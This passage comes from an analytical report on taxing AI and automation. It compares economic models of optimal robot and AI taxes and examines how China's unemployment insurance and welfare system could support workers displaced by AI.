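American legislators have since made more concrete proposals. Casar's bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would tax sales of AI, wherever the servers are, and spend the revenue on public jobs in fields such as housing, child care and care for the elderly. The same week, Wyden's staff published their plan to tax data centres in the United States, whatever they are used for. They asked for comments on how to use the money and said Wyden would give priority to people harmed by the spread of AI. Jiang's label suggests a third aim, to tax the replacement of workers, which is the hardest of the three to administer.

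Participants at an International Monetary Fund forum in October also debated taxing chips, computing power and AI services, according to the Thai news site Bangkokbiznews (2026). One argument was that slowing the replacement of workers might protect jobs but would also delay gains in productivity and wages.

No country appears to have enacted a tax on jobs replaced by AI, or a national tax on tokens. According to Chen, the European Parliament rejected a robot tax by a large majority in 2017 for fear of harming innovation and competitiveness. South Korea only reduced a tax credit. In the United States, Casar's plan is a bill and Wyden's is a staff paper, with draft legislation promised for the autumn. China already charges VAT on AI services, as it does on most other services, regardless of whether they replace workers.

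## How high the tax should be

Jiang has not named a rate, and a government cannot sensibly choose one before deciding what the tax is for. It may want to raise money, to discourage firms from replacing workers with AI when this does more harm than good, or to move income from the owners of firms to workers. Faivre and Cen (2026) likewise argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* against seeing AI taxes only as a way to correct harm.

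A tax meant to raise money should change firms' behaviour as little as possible, which favours a low rate on a broad base such as all consumption. A tax meant to discourage harmful replacement of workers should equal the harm, and it succeeds when firms change their plans, even if it raises little money. If the aim is to move income to workers, the right rate depends on how much the tax changes wages and profits, and on whether another tax could do the same at less cost.

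### A charge of 12,000 yuan

Economists call a tax equal to the harm done to others a Pigouvian tax, after the English economist Arthur Pigou. Suppose a firm saves 20,000 yuan by replacing a clerk with AI, and this costs other people 12,000 yuan, mainly the clerk's lost income. Society gains 8,000 yuan overall. A second firm would save only 5,000 yuan from a replacement that does the same harm, so society would lose 7,000 yuan overall. Without a tax, both firms replace their clerks, because neither has to pay the 12,000 yuan.

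| Charge per replacement (yuan) | Firm that saves 20,000 | Firm that saves 5,000 | Combined gain for everyone (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Replaces its clerk | Replaces its clerk | 1,000 |
| 12,000 | Replaces its clerk | Keeps its clerk | 8,000 |
| 100,000 | Keeps its clerk | Keeps its clerk | 0 |

A charge of 12,000 yuan leaves the first firm with a gain of 8,000, so it goes ahead. The second firm would lose 7,000 yuan, so it keeps its clerk. The charge doesn't appear in the last column because the state receives what the firm pays.

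The last row shows a charge equal to the clerk's yearly wage, here 100,000 yuan. It also stops the worthwhile replacement, though it may seem fair because the clerk has lost that wage. A clerk who finds an equally good job after about six weeks loses only about 12,000 yuan. The wage can also be too low a charge. A 50-year-old bookkeeper who has to take a job paying 30,000 yuan less for ten years loses 300,000 yuan.

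The harm therefore depends on how long people are out of work and what they earn afterwards. Lost social insurance contributions count too, for as long as the clerk has no insured job. Unemployment benefit does not add to the harm, because it only moves part of the clerk's loss to the state. Officials could hardly work this out for each person, so they would have to charge an average. The average would be too high for a programmer who finds work in a week and too low for the bookkeeper.

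### The case against taxing machines

Most economists start from the view that governments should not tax goods that firms use in production. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, trace this view to a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. Suppose a firm can do a task with AI for 90,000 yuan or with workers for 100,000, and the workers could easily find other jobs. If the state puts a 15,000 yuan tax on the AI, the firm uses workers. The task now costs 10,000 yuan more than it needs to, and the state collects nothing from the tax. The state would do better to let the firm use AI and tax what people earn or buy.

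The theorem holds only if the government can tax every kind of good and labour at a separate rate. It could then tax clerks less if AI reduced their pay. But real governments tax people by income, so a clerk and an engineer who earn the same owe the same. A tax on machines can then help clerks indirectly, by keeping up demand for their work.

This works only if clerks and engineers are not interchangeable. If they were, their relative pay would not depend on how many machines firms used, and taxing machines would not help clerks. The theorem also leaves out harm that firms do to others, such as the 12,000 yuan in the example. Economists who favour an automation tax usually base their case on one of these two gaps, either the limits of the income tax or the harm to others.

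### A robot tax that disappears after 30 years

Rebelo and colleagues base their argument on the limits of the income tax. Their model has routine workers, whom robots replace, and non-routine workers, whom robots make more productive. As robots get cheaper, the pay gap between the two groups widens. The government wants to help routine workers, but it can see only what people earn, not what they could earn.

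Suppose routine workers earn 300 yuan in an eight-hour day and non-routine workers earn 600. A non-routine worker can earn 300 yuan in four hours. If the government is very generous to people who earn 300 yuan, some non-routine workers will cut their hours to qualify. If a robot tax narrows the gap so that non-routine workers earn 500 yuan a day, they need almost five hours to earn 300. They then have less reason to cut their hours, so the government can be more generous to routine workers. It has to weigh this benefit against the output lost because firms use fewer robots.

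People in the model choose an occupation before they start work and cannot change it during their 40-year careers. Rebelo and colleagues fitted the model to American pay and employment between 1987 and 2017. The best robot tax was 5.1% of the purchase price in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the one after that, and then zero. American taxes on equipment were already equivalent to about 1.8% of the purchase price, so even the first rate is a modest increase.

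The tax disappears because the workers it helps eventually retire. Older routine workers chose their occupations before robots became cheap, and the government can't change that choice now. Young people can still choose non-routine work, and the government in the model encourages them to by making routine work less attractive to newcomers.

Faster progress does not justify a lasting tax either. When Rebelo and colleagues assumed that robot prices would fall as quickly as computer prices did between 1995 and 2015, the best tax rose to 5.7% in the first decade but fell to 0.2% in the second and zero in the third. By then non-routine workers earned about five times as much as routine workers. Robots had become so cheap that taxing them to keep people in routine work made little sense, so the government supported routine workers through the income tax instead.

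Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates argued for a robot tax to replace the income tax that displaced workers no longer pay. That reason does not apply in this model, because automation raises total output and tax revenue.

The model suits factory robots better than AI that does analysis or writes code, because such AI may leave young people no safe "non-routine" occupation to choose. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) instead divides workers into cognitive and manual, and assumes that AI lowers cognitive pay relative to manual pay. It concludes that the government should subsidise AI while cognitive workers are better off, because AI then narrows the gap. Once AI has cut cognitive pay so far that cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs, the government should tax AI and subsidise manual work.

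Some Chinese office workers already take delivery work after losing their jobs. This is not quite the signal that Growiec and colleagues describe, because in their model everyone can find work and people change jobs for better pay. A dismissed editor may deliver meals because no publisher is hiring, even though editing still pays more. The model also gives only the point at which a subsidy should turn into a tax, not the tax rate.

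### Working back from wages

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, avoid detailed assumptions about which jobs robots do. They assume competitive markets and an income tax that treats everyone with the same earnings alike, and ask how one more robot changes wages at each level of pay. If robots widen pay gaps, the government has to redistribute more to keep everyone as well off as before. That weakens the incentive to work, and the state loses income tax. The robot tax charges buyers for this loss:

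robot tax ≈ income tax rate on an extra dollar × (total earnings ÷ spending on robots) × response of work to pay × widening of pay gaps

The last term is the percentage by which pay gaps widen when the number of robots rises by 1%. In the American data it averaged about 0.005. Total earnings were 245 times spending on robots, and the response of work to pay was about one third. With an illustrative income tax rate of 10%, the formula gives 0.10 × 245 × ⅓ × 0.005, or about 4.1%. Costinot and Werning did the calculation separately for each tenth of the wage distribution and got 4.28%. Under other assumptions, they got between about 3.8% and 6.4%.

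Those figures come from a draft of April 2022. The published version gives a range of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, according to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), an article for MIT's news office. Both versions use a study of American industrial robots between 1990 and 2007, which found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced wages by about 0.4%. Because robots changed wages only modestly and the income tax already narrows differences in take-home pay, a robot tax would add little. Werning told Dizikes that supporters of a steep tax were "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

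Costinot and Werning also found that the best tax can fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows. In a simple version of their model, the wages of different workers respond less to each additional machine when firms already have many.

Neither robot model supports a low percentage rate on AI services. In the earlier example, an insurer used 500 million tokens a year to do one clerk's work. At the average Chinese price of 13.46 yuan per million, those tokens would cost about 6,700 yuan, and a 4% tax would add less than 300 yuan. If AI at that price widened pay gaps as much as robots did, Costinot and Werning's formula would give a much higher rate, because total earnings would be a larger multiple of spending on AI. No comparable estimate exists of AI's effect on wages in China.

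### When dismissed workers are also customers

A tax based on harm to others can be much higher. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that firms automate too much even though they can all see the consequences. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker then spends less, and that loss is spread over every firm selling to the same customers.

They write the spending lost with each replaced worker as ℓ = λ(1 − η)w, where *w* is the wage, η is the share of lost income that a new job or a benefit replaces, and λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products. If the wage is 100,000 yuan, η is 0.3 and λ is 0.5, the worker's income falls by 70,000 yuan and the industry loses 35,000 yuan in sales.

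If the industry has seven firms of equal size, each loses 5,000 yuan of sales. The firm that replaced the worker considers only its own loss, not the 30,000 yuan its six rivals lose. The tax that corrects this is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*), where ℓ is the total loss of sales and *N* is the number of firms, or 30,000 yuan here. If AI does the job for 30,000 yuan, the firm saves 70,000 before the cost of fitting AI into its work. The tax would cut replacements by almost half, but some would still be worthwhile.

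The charge is well below the wage because displaced workers recover part of their income and spend only part of it in the industry. If new jobs and benefits replaced 90% of lost income, the charge would be about 4,300 yuan. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy.

A tax on profits doesn't correct the problem in this model. If the state takes 40% of profit, the choice that earned a firm the most before tax still earns it the most afterwards. A universal basic income, the same payment to everyone whether they work or not, doesn't help either. It supports spending, but firms benefit from that spending whether or not they replace their staff. An agreement among firms would collapse because each would gain by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation itself fully removes the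 problem.

That conclusion depends heavily on what the model leaves out. It has one industry and one period, and in the basic version wages are fixed and owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Output also stays the same when AI replaces people, so the lost spending appears entirely as lower prices. Customers who keep their incomes gain from the lower prices, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't count that gain because they measure welfare by wages and profits in money. They concede that in a version where AI raises output, their measure understates the real gains in consumption.

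A government that kept total spending steady as people lost their jobs could also offset much of the lost demand. Nobody has yet observed falling profits alongside mass layoffs, which would be the clearest sign of the trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe their result as a structural weakness that could cause trouble later, not as an account of the economy today.

### If wages no longer pay for the state

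*Public Finance in the Age of AI*, by Korinek and Lockwood, examines how a state can raise money as AI gradually takes over most work. If wages make up 60% of national income and the state taxes them at 25%, it collects 15% of national income. If wages fall to 20% of national income, the same rate raises 5%, and even a 100% tax could raise no more than 20%.

As long as people still do most of the consuming, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes. A permanent 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth. Someone with 100 yuan can buy goods worth 80 and pays the other 20 in tax, whether the money came from a salary or from shares. Owners therefore contribute when they spend, but the tax does not discourage them from investing. They combine the tax with an equal payment to everyone to make it fairer to poor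 people, who spend most of their income.

For the same reason, they would not tax a normal return on capital today, but would heavily tax returns above it where officials can identify them. They accept taxes on robots and computing power only in a later, more speculative stage. In that stage, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems better than people at most valuable work, produces most output and reinvests it without any person consuming the proceeds. In a simple model of that stage, the best annual tax on AGI's capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. They compare the problem to a harvest, because taking more now leaves less to grow.

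Korinek and Lockwood deliberately leave out taxes meant to change behaviour. Their recommendation of a zero tax rate on AI used by businesses is only about how to raise revenue, so it doesn't contradict a Pigouvian charge. Korinek holds an unpaid position on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, which had no part in the analysis.

| Model | What the tax is for | Rate | On a machine or yearly wage of 100,000 yuan |
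|---|---|---|---|
| Rebelo and colleagues | Helping routine workers | 5.1% of the robot's price, zero after three decades | 5,100, falling to 0 |
| Costinot and Werning, published version | Offsetting wider pay gaps | 1% to 3.7% of the robot's value | 1,000 to 3,700 |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, seven firms | Paying for lost demand | 30% of the wage | 30,000 |
| Korinek and Lockwood, for now | Raising revenue | None on AI that businesses use | 0 |

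The robot models give low tax rates partly because everyone in them keeps working, at lower pay, and because the income tax does most of the redistribution. Both models redistribute income between groups of workers. Robot makers earn no excess profit in either model, so neither gives a rate for moving income from owners to workers. Korinek and Lockwood's taxes on consumption and unusually high returns suit that aim better.

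### The dispute over labour's share

Much of the argument for taxing capital rests on the claim that workers receive a shrinking share of income. Michel, an American tax analyst, replies in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that labour's share of US income, after taxes and depreciation, is close to its long-run average of 69%. Bastani and Waldenström (2024), in *AI, Automation and Taxation*, found that between 1995 and 2021 labour's share fell in the United States, rose in France, Italy and Britain, and was fairly stable in most other rich OECD countries.

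How far labour's share has fallen depends partly on how researchers treat depreciation. Computers and software wear out or become obsolete quickly, so firms spend more of their income on replacing them. If researchers count that spending as income from capital, labour's share falls more steeply, as Bastani and Waldenström note. Leaving it out gives a better idea of what owners can spend, which supports Michel's view of who has become richer so far. But nearly all of these figures date from before AI began to do much office work.

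The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, estimates in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* that labour's share would have to drop from 57% to about 52% in a single year before US tax revenue fell below the previous year's $4.7 trillion. The share would have to fall to about 21% to keep revenue below that level for ten years. It has declined by an average of only 0.1 percentage points a year over the past 73 years.

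This is a weak test of whether the state can pay its bills. The calculation assumes that the economy grows by more than 4% a year, including inflation, so pensions and public salaries would rise too. Revenue would not fall, but with labour's share at 52%, the government would have about $0.2 trillion less than if the share had held steady. Job losses would also increase the need for benefits. However, ITIF counts no extra tax on the profits that replace wages, so it overstates the loss.

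Michel also argues that workers end up paying taxes on capital. If investors need an 8% return after tax and the state takes a quarter of returns, they will reject any project that earns less than about 10.7% before tax. Firms then buy fewer tools, and workers produce and earn less. Michel is particularly critical of taxes on computing power and relies on Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, which separates taxes on owning AI hardware from taxes on using it and treats a tax on ownership as a tax on capital.

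This objection is strong for a general tax on investment but weaker for a tax on returns far above 8%, because investors would go ahead with projects that profitable despite the tax. Michel would tax such returns at the same rate as wages. The objection also assumes that new tools make workers more valuable. That was broadly true in the American factories that hired more people after buying machines, but it may not be true for a claims clerk whose whole job AI can do.

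Michel also argues that payroll taxes do not penalise hiring, because employers recover them by paying lower wages. That is plausible over many years, but a manager in China who is deciding this year whether to replace a clerk on a fixed salary with AI can still save the payroll taxes by doing so.

The figures on labour's share of income therefore give China little reason to raise taxes on capital generally. They matter much less for a Pigouvian charge, because replacing a clerk can cost other people 12,000 yuan even when labour's share is stable. Graduates can also go without a first job while higher pay for experienced staff keeps that share steady.

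### A rate that follows wages

All of these rates depend on whether AI mostly replaces workers or mostly helps them, which nobody yet knows. Choi and Connell used an established model of automation to compare policies in both cases. A tax suited to an economy where AI replaces workers did large damage when AI helped them instead, and a policy suited to AI that helps workers failed when it replaced them. They propose taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidising it when real wages rise. This was the only policy they compared that left people better off in both cases.

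To put this into practice, they would first remove the existing tax difference between capital and labour, then introduce a national sales tax on the use of AI. An independent labour-market body would adjust the rate in response to unemployment caused by AI or to changes in real wages. For an invented example, suppose the rate were twice the percentage fall in real wages. A firm that spends 100,000 yuan on AI services would pay 6,000 yuan in tax if wages fell by 3%, and would receive 4,000 yuan if they rose by 2%.

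Under such a rule, legislators would not have to predict how AI will develop, but they would have to choose the right wages to tie the tax to. Advertised pay in Chinese occupations exposed to AI rose while employers recruited fewer beginners, so a rule tied to advertised pay could subsidise AI while hiring of beginners was falling. Average wages can also fall because of a property slump or weak exports, and the state would then tax AI for a fall it had not caused.

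A better indicator would combine first-time hiring in occupations exposed to AI with what displaced workers earn a year later, comparing each with less exposed occupations. Data on both would arrive late, and the comparison would be open to dispute. The body that produces the indicator would need some independence from the ministries that promote AI. China's statistics bureau is the obvious candidate, but it answers to the State Council, which also oversees those ministries.

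### Chinese conditions

The robot models assume an income tax that reaches most workers, but many people in China pay little or none. In Costinot and Werning's formula, a low income tax rate leads to a low robot tax, because the state has little income tax to lose. A low robot tax would be the wrong conclusion if Chinese income tax is low because it is hard to collect, rather than because the government is content with the distribution of income.

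Costinot and Werning also calculated the best tax on machines for a government that cannot change its income tax. It ranged from a subsidy of 11% to a tax of 126%, depending on how much the government cared about the poorest people. Even the best machine tax achieved far less than reforming the income tax would have. For China, that favours broadening the income tax over setting a very high rate on machines.

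The people affected also differ in age. Rebelo and colleagues phase out their tax as older workers retire, because young people can train for something else. In China the hiring freeze has so far mainly affected beginners. A student who graduated in accounting in 2026 has already made the choice that is final in the model, and could be working until the 2060s. If retraining is as hard as Jiang says, there will still be a case for helping this group in 30 years, but that case may disappear much sooner if young graduates can change course within a few years.

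Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's argument about lost customers is weaker for exporters. A Chinese factory that sells mostly abroad loses few sales when Chinese clerks lose their pay, so λ, the share of workers' income that returns to the industry, is low, and so is the tax. The argument applies better to restaurants, shops and local services, which depend on Chinese households and where many competing firms each bear only a small part of the lost demand. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also warn that a country acting alone could drive automated production abroad.

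All the models also assume that firms try to maximise profit. The Chinese government gives state-owned companies other duties, including keeping people employed, and their recruitment for routine jobs held up when private firms cut theirs. A charge for replacing workers would therefore fall mostly on private employers.

Rebelo and colleagues' schedule works only if the government keeps its promise to end the tax. Each decade the government would be tempted to extend the tax, because by then another group of workers would be stuck in routine jobs. Students who expected an extension would have less reason to avoid those jobs. A Chinese law could set an end date, but students would have to believe it when they chose their degrees.

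## How the money could protect displaced workers

Jiang has not said who should receive money from a stronger safety net, or how much. China's protection for people who lose their jobs depends on employment contracts and contributions. It helps long-serving office workers most and young people who haven't found a job least, although the hiring freeze has so far affected beginners most.

### An office worker, a courier and a graduate

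Under the Labour Contract Law, an employer that dismisses a worker who has done nothing wrong generally owes a month's pay for each year of service, or twice that if the dismissal is unlawful. A clerk in Sichuan who earns 100,000 yuan a year and is lawfully laid off after six years should get about 50,000 yuan.

The clerk can also claim unemployment benefit. Claimants must have contributed for at least a year, lost their job against their will and registered as looking for work. The benefit lasts up to 12 months for people with one to five years of contributions, 18 months for those with five to ten, and 24 months for those with more. Each province sets the amount, normally between the minimum living allowance and the minimum wage. Sichuan pays 90% of the minimum wage, according to 金融界's *每收入100元就要花掉97.4元，失业保险基金紧平衡成常态，谁最受影响？* (2026). At that rate, if the minimum wage is 2,300 yuan a month,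 the clerk gets 2,070 yuan, a quarter of the old salary. The insurance fund also pays the clerk's health contributions.

After 18 months, only the minimum living allowance is left. It tops up poor households' income to a local standard, which at the end of 2025 averaged 832 yuan a month per person in cities and 621 yuan in the countryside, according to the statistics bureau's social report for that year. If the clerk has one child and a partner who earns 4,000 yuan a month, the household has about 1,333 yuan per person, so it gets nothing.

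Help with retraining is modest. 张 (2026) reports in *人社部：上半年城镇新增就业695万人，三项社会保险基金累计结余突破11万亿元* that insured employees and people on unemployment benefit who earn a vocational certificate can claim up to 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 yuan, depending on its level, and usually only once a year. An employee's certificate has to match the employer's industry, unless it is for a digital or green occupation or one on a local list of shortages. A bookkeeper who expects layoffs and wants to change industries therefore has a limited choice of qualifying certificates. The government also subsidised more than 5.5 million course places in the first half of 2026, according to 中国网's *中国发布丨上半年全国城镇新增就业695万人，城镇调查失业率平均值5.2%* (2026).

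A courier without an employment contract has much less protection. Suppose delivery robots take half the courier's orders and monthly income falls from 5,000 yuan, close to the average for migrant workers, to 2,500. The courier gets no severance pay because nobody has dismissed them, and unemployment insurance generally covers only people with an employer. About 29.9 million people belong to a pilot insurance scheme for platform workers, but it covers injuries on the job, not lost orders.

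The graduate has no employer to claim severance from, has made no contributions to qualify for benefit, and cannot get the certificate subsidy, which requires 12 months of insurance. The graduate can still get advice, job listings, traineeships and, if in difficulty, one-to-one help from an official. This group could be large. 新华社's *稳就业促增收，2026年将这样发力* (2026) gives an official forecast of 12.7 million graduates for 2026, 480,000 more than the year before.

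### A fund with little to spare

At the end of 2025, unemployment insurance covered 249 million people and 5.57 million were receiving benefits, according to 财新's *2025年失业保险发放1616亿元保生活待遇 同比增长超30%* (2026). About 475 million people had jobs in towns and cities that year, and urban unemployment averaged 5.2%, which implies that roughly 26 million people were unemployed and only about a fifth of them were receiving benefits.

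Even so, the fund ran a deficit of 9.13 billion yuan. Caixin Global's *China’s Unemployment Insurance Fund Posts Deficit as Benefit Payments Jump* (2026) attributes this to rising payments and reduced contribution rates. Living benefits, which include the health contributions, rose by 34% to 161.6 billion yuan. Total spending was 216.5 billion, and the fund had 325.3 billion in reserve at the end of the year, enough for 18 months at that rate, down from about 26 months in 2023. The fund returned to a small surplus in the first eight months of 2026, when it collected 145.3 billion yuan and spent 141.6 billion.

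The contribution rate for the fund has been reduced to 1% of wages. According to the human resources ministry, the reduction saved employers 187.4 billion yuan in 2025, almost as much as the fund collected. A levy of one yuan per million tokens would raise between 51 billion and 183 billion yuan a year at the levels of use reported in 2026, so ending the reduction would raise slightly more than the highest estimate for the levy. But ending it would also make employing people more expensive, which is the bias in the tax rules that Jiang complains about, and this is a good reason to look for the money somewhere other than wages.

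Each province depends mainly on its own fund, which also makes the national reserve less useful than it looks. A province with less than a year's reserves may not pay certificate subsidies or rebates to employers, and 金融界 reports that some places have been in this position for two years running. Training money can therefore run out where unemployment is worst. An AI tax would have the same problem if the cities where AI companies are based kept the revenue. Tang Jue, who teaches public administration at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, told the newspaper Times Weekly, in an article that 金融界 republished, that provinces with a surplus should share it with those in deficit.

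Tang would also cut the rebates, which cost 33.6 billion yuan in 2025 and are meant to reward firms for not dismissing people. Tang's team found that the rebates did very little to reduce layoffs at listed companies. They have little effect because they are small. The ministry's 2025 notice lets a large firm recover at most 30% of the unemployment contributions that it and its staff paid the year before. On a salary of 100,000 yuan, those contributions are 1,000 yuan, so the rebate is at most 300 yuan. A company with 1,000 employees on that salary that dismissed 70 of them would exceed a typical limit of 5.5% and lose up to 300,000 yuan, the same as three of their salaries for a year.

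Firms that were not planning layoffs collect the rebate anyway, and according to Tang, others can adjust the number of staff they insure so that their dismissal rate looks low enough to qualify. Both problems matter for Jiang's October idea of favouring firms that keep or add staff. A tax break large enough to change an employer's staffing decisions would cost far more than these rebates, and most of the money would go to firms that would have kept their staff without it.

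### Proof that AI took the job

Reserving the revenue from a special tax on AI firms or their customers for people displaced by AI would be hard, though it may seem fair. Claimants would find it even harder than tax officials to prove why a job ended. A clerk's dismissal letter may mention only "restructuring". The employer holds the software contracts and staffing plans that would show more, and has a strong reason to withhold them if a successful claim could lead to a tax bill.

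The courier would have to show that robots caused the fall in orders. But the cause may be competition from office workers who lost their jobs to AI and also turned to deliveries, in which case AI is still responsible, but indirectly. The graduate would have to prove that a firm would have advertised a job and given it to them if it had not bought AI.

The United States long ran a programme of this kind for people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Groups of workers had to petition the Labor Department, which investigated whether imports or moving work abroad had contributed to the layoffs. That is simpler than deciding whether AI contributed, because customs records show imports and there is no public record of what a company's software does.

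In its opinions of 23 October, the State Council calls for guidance, training and job placement for eligible workers displaced by AI, but promises unemployment benefit only to people with insurance. Misjudging who qualifies does little harm when the help is careers advice, but with a payment of 2,000 yuan a month it could leave one of two equally poor neighbours with nothing.

Paying everyone would avoid that but cost much more. On the 2025 figures, about 21 million unemployed people in towns and cities were not receiving benefits. Paying each of them 2,000 yuan a month would cost about 500 billion yuan a year, more than twice the unemployment fund's total spending now. A real scheme could cost less, because some of them left their jobs by choice or will soon find another, but no plausible token levy would pay for it.

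A government could compromise by listing occupations instead of judging individual cases. For example, if first-time hiring of bookkeepers fell far behind hiring in occupations less exposed to AI, every unemployed bookkeeper could get a longer benefit, and accounting graduates could get one for the first time. Officials already list shortage occupations for the certificate subsidy. Some recipients would have lost their jobs for reasons other than AI, but they would need support too.

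### Cash, courses or a top-up to lower pay

Cash is the easiest help to deliver, and it lets people look for suitable work instead of taking the first job they find. By itself it does little for a clerk whose occupation is disappearing, so Jiang and most other Chinese economists also want retraining. But retraining works only if someone can predict which skills will still be valuable. Xia Xue, the former employee of a short-drama company, trained as an AI video editor but still lost her job.

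A 2,000-yuan subsidy also pays for little more than a short course and an examination. Farquharson reports that Chinese proposals for "skills accounts" would pool money from the state, employers and employees to pay for longer training. If each paid in 500 yuan a year, a worker would have 7,500 yuan after five years. However, the employer's share would add to the cost of hiring, and couriers have no employer to pay it. New graduates would start with an empty account just when they needed the money. Revenue from an AI tax could replace the employer's share and give graduates an opening balance.

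Wage insurance helps people who find work at lower pay. Under the American trade programme, workers aged 50 and over could receive half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, within a limit. On those terms, a 50-year-old bookkeeper who took a job paying 30,000 yuan a year less would receive 15,000 yuan a year, which is less than unemployment benefit would cost the state.

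Wage insurance would not help people who cannot find a job, or graduates, who have no old wage to insure. Employers might also offer less if they knew that the state would make up half the difference from a worker's old wage. In China, the payments would be easiest to administer for people who move from one contract to another. An editor who switches to delivering meals has an income that varies from week to week, and officials would have to check it with the delivery platform.

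The graduate therefore needs cash and a first job, the older bookkeeper would gain most from wage insurance, and the courier first needs to be covered by the system.

### Cai Fang's more universal protection

Two days after Jiang's June speech, Cai Fang set out a broader plan on the front page of Study Times, the newspaper of the Communist Party's central school for officials. Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* translates the article, which doesn't mention a tax on AI. Cai wants lower eligibility thresholds and a more generous minimum living allowance that reaches more people. He also wants the government to be the main funder of lifelong training, with no arbitrary limit on how often a person can train.

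A system that helps only deserving cases has to distinguish people who cannot find work from people who do not want it. In the 2025 paper *人工智能时代的社会保障*, Cai argues that AI is making this impossible, because nobody can predict which skills it will complement and which it will replace. Workers are therefore not at fault if their skills don't match the available jobs, and it may be sensible for them to wait and watch before choosing a new occupation. Cai concludes that society should give people room to wait and to make mistakes.

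This argument applies well to the accounting graduate of 2026, who chose a subject before anyone knew how AI would affect it. It is less convincing as a case for ending all checks, because officials may not know why someone is out of work but can still see whether the household has other income.

Cai uses universal basic income as a guide for expanding the minimum living allowance but does not suggest adopting it in full. This is understandable, because paying the urban allowance of 832 yuan a month to all 1.4 billion people would cost about 14 trillion yuan a year, more than twice VAT revenue.

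Cai would also turn the basic pension for rural residents and city dwellers outside the employee scheme into a payment to all older people, with no contributions required. Roughly 180 million people draw this pension, and most get very little. The government raised the minimum by 20 yuan a month in 2025. Raising everyone's pension by 100 yuan a month would cost about 216 billion yuan a year, more than the highest estimate for the token levy. The courier, who may have contributed little while working, would benefit in old age. The graduate would wait some 40 years for the payment, though young people might gain sooner if they needed to send less money to their parents.

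Another proposal is to move gradually from a minimum wage to a living wage, one high enough for a decent standard of living. This would help people who lose an office job and end up in badly paid work. It would not help people with no job, or generally couriers without contracts, since minimum-wage law doesn't usually cover them. It would also make employing people more expensive relative to using machines. If a firm had to pay a cleaner 1,000 yuan a month more, a cleaning robot would save it an extra 12,000 yuan a year, plus contributions.

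To pay for all this, Cai would first move public spending from "things" to "people", because further investment in buildings and equipment brings diminishing returns. In 2020, according to the paper, China's government spent 17.8% of GDP on social purposes, about 71% of the average for countries with incomes per head between $12,000 and $30,000. Its total spending was about 84% of their average. On these figures, China could raise social spending to about 21% of GDP by dividing its budget as those countries do, but it would need more revenue or debt to reach their level of about 25%. Less public construction would also put building workers out of work at a time when office workers are losing their jobs.

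The second source is borrowing. Cai describes the usual choices as growing first and sharing later or doing both together, but recommends sharing first to support growth. If AI is going to make the country much richer, the state can borrow against that wealth now and repay the debt out of higher output. If the money improves people's skills, the next generation would inherit an asset as well as the debt.

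That depends on AI raising output as much as Cai expects and on the state being able to tax the gains. If competition passes the gains on to foreign customers, or companies move their profits abroad, the state will still owe the debt but lack the income to repay it. An AI tax therefore partly complements Cai's plan, since a state that borrows against future AI income needs some way to collect it.

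### Weak demand and the fear of handouts

Xi Jinping has long resisted direct payments to households and feared that they would set a precedent that could backfire on the party, according to Bloomberg's *Xi’s AI Nightmare Is an Out-of-Control Welfare State* (2026). In December 2021 he told economic officials that some countries had "embraced populism". A permanent income for anyone without work would directly contradict this view. Training, insurance that people have paid into and help for the very poor are easier to reconcile with it.

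Despite this resistance, the government began paying a childcare allowance in 2025, and that year's plan to boost consumption encouraged local authorities that could afford it to give extra money to people in hardship. Lou Jiwei, finance minister from 2013 to 2016, wanted to go further and raise consumption with temporary direct subsidies to low- and middle-income households (*Lou Jiwei on Key Challenges in China's Next Fiscal and Tax System*, translated by Wang, 2024).

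Weak consumption is probably the argument most likely to persuade a government that distrusts welfare. In a forum speech published as *蔡昉：拥抱人工智能，必须投资于人* (2026), Cai said AI could worsen the problem in two ways. Firms may produce the same amount with fewer workers, leaving workers with less to spend, or they may produce more than people can afford to buy. Cai also said that incomes in the rich countries of the OECD are about as unequal before taxes and benefits as Chinese incomes are after them. Those countries then use taxes, benefits and public services to reduce inequality substantially. In recent years they have relied more on benefits and public services and less on taxes. On that evidence, how the state spends the revenue from an AI tax may matter more to workers than which tax it chooses.

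Poorer households also spend a larger share of their income. In 2025, rural residents spent about 83% of their disposable income and urban residents about 63%, according to the National Bureau of Statistics (国家统计局). If a million people received 24 billion yuan and spent it at the rural rate, consumption would rise by about 20 billion yuan. That is only 0.05% of the roughly 41 trillion yuan Chinese households spend each year.

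The larger effect would have to come from people who still have jobs. If better protection against unemployment and poverty in old age led households to save less and spend 1% more, consumption would rise by over 400 billion yuan. Cai relies on this effect when arguing that public services make people more willing to spend. It is plausible, but people would have to trust the protection to last, and a temporary scheme with uncertain funding is unlikely to convince them.

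### VAT and a fund of its own

Most Chinese proposals for better social security rely on VAT, and Lou's 2024 speech helps explain why. Social insurance contributions were already high by international standards, and no more than 5% of the population paid personal income tax. The standard VAT rate, however, had fallen from 17% to 13% since 2018, and Lou suggested restoring it. VAT already brings in more than 6 trillion yuan a year, so a 5% increase in that revenue would raise over 300 billion yuan, several times the lower estimates for a token levy.

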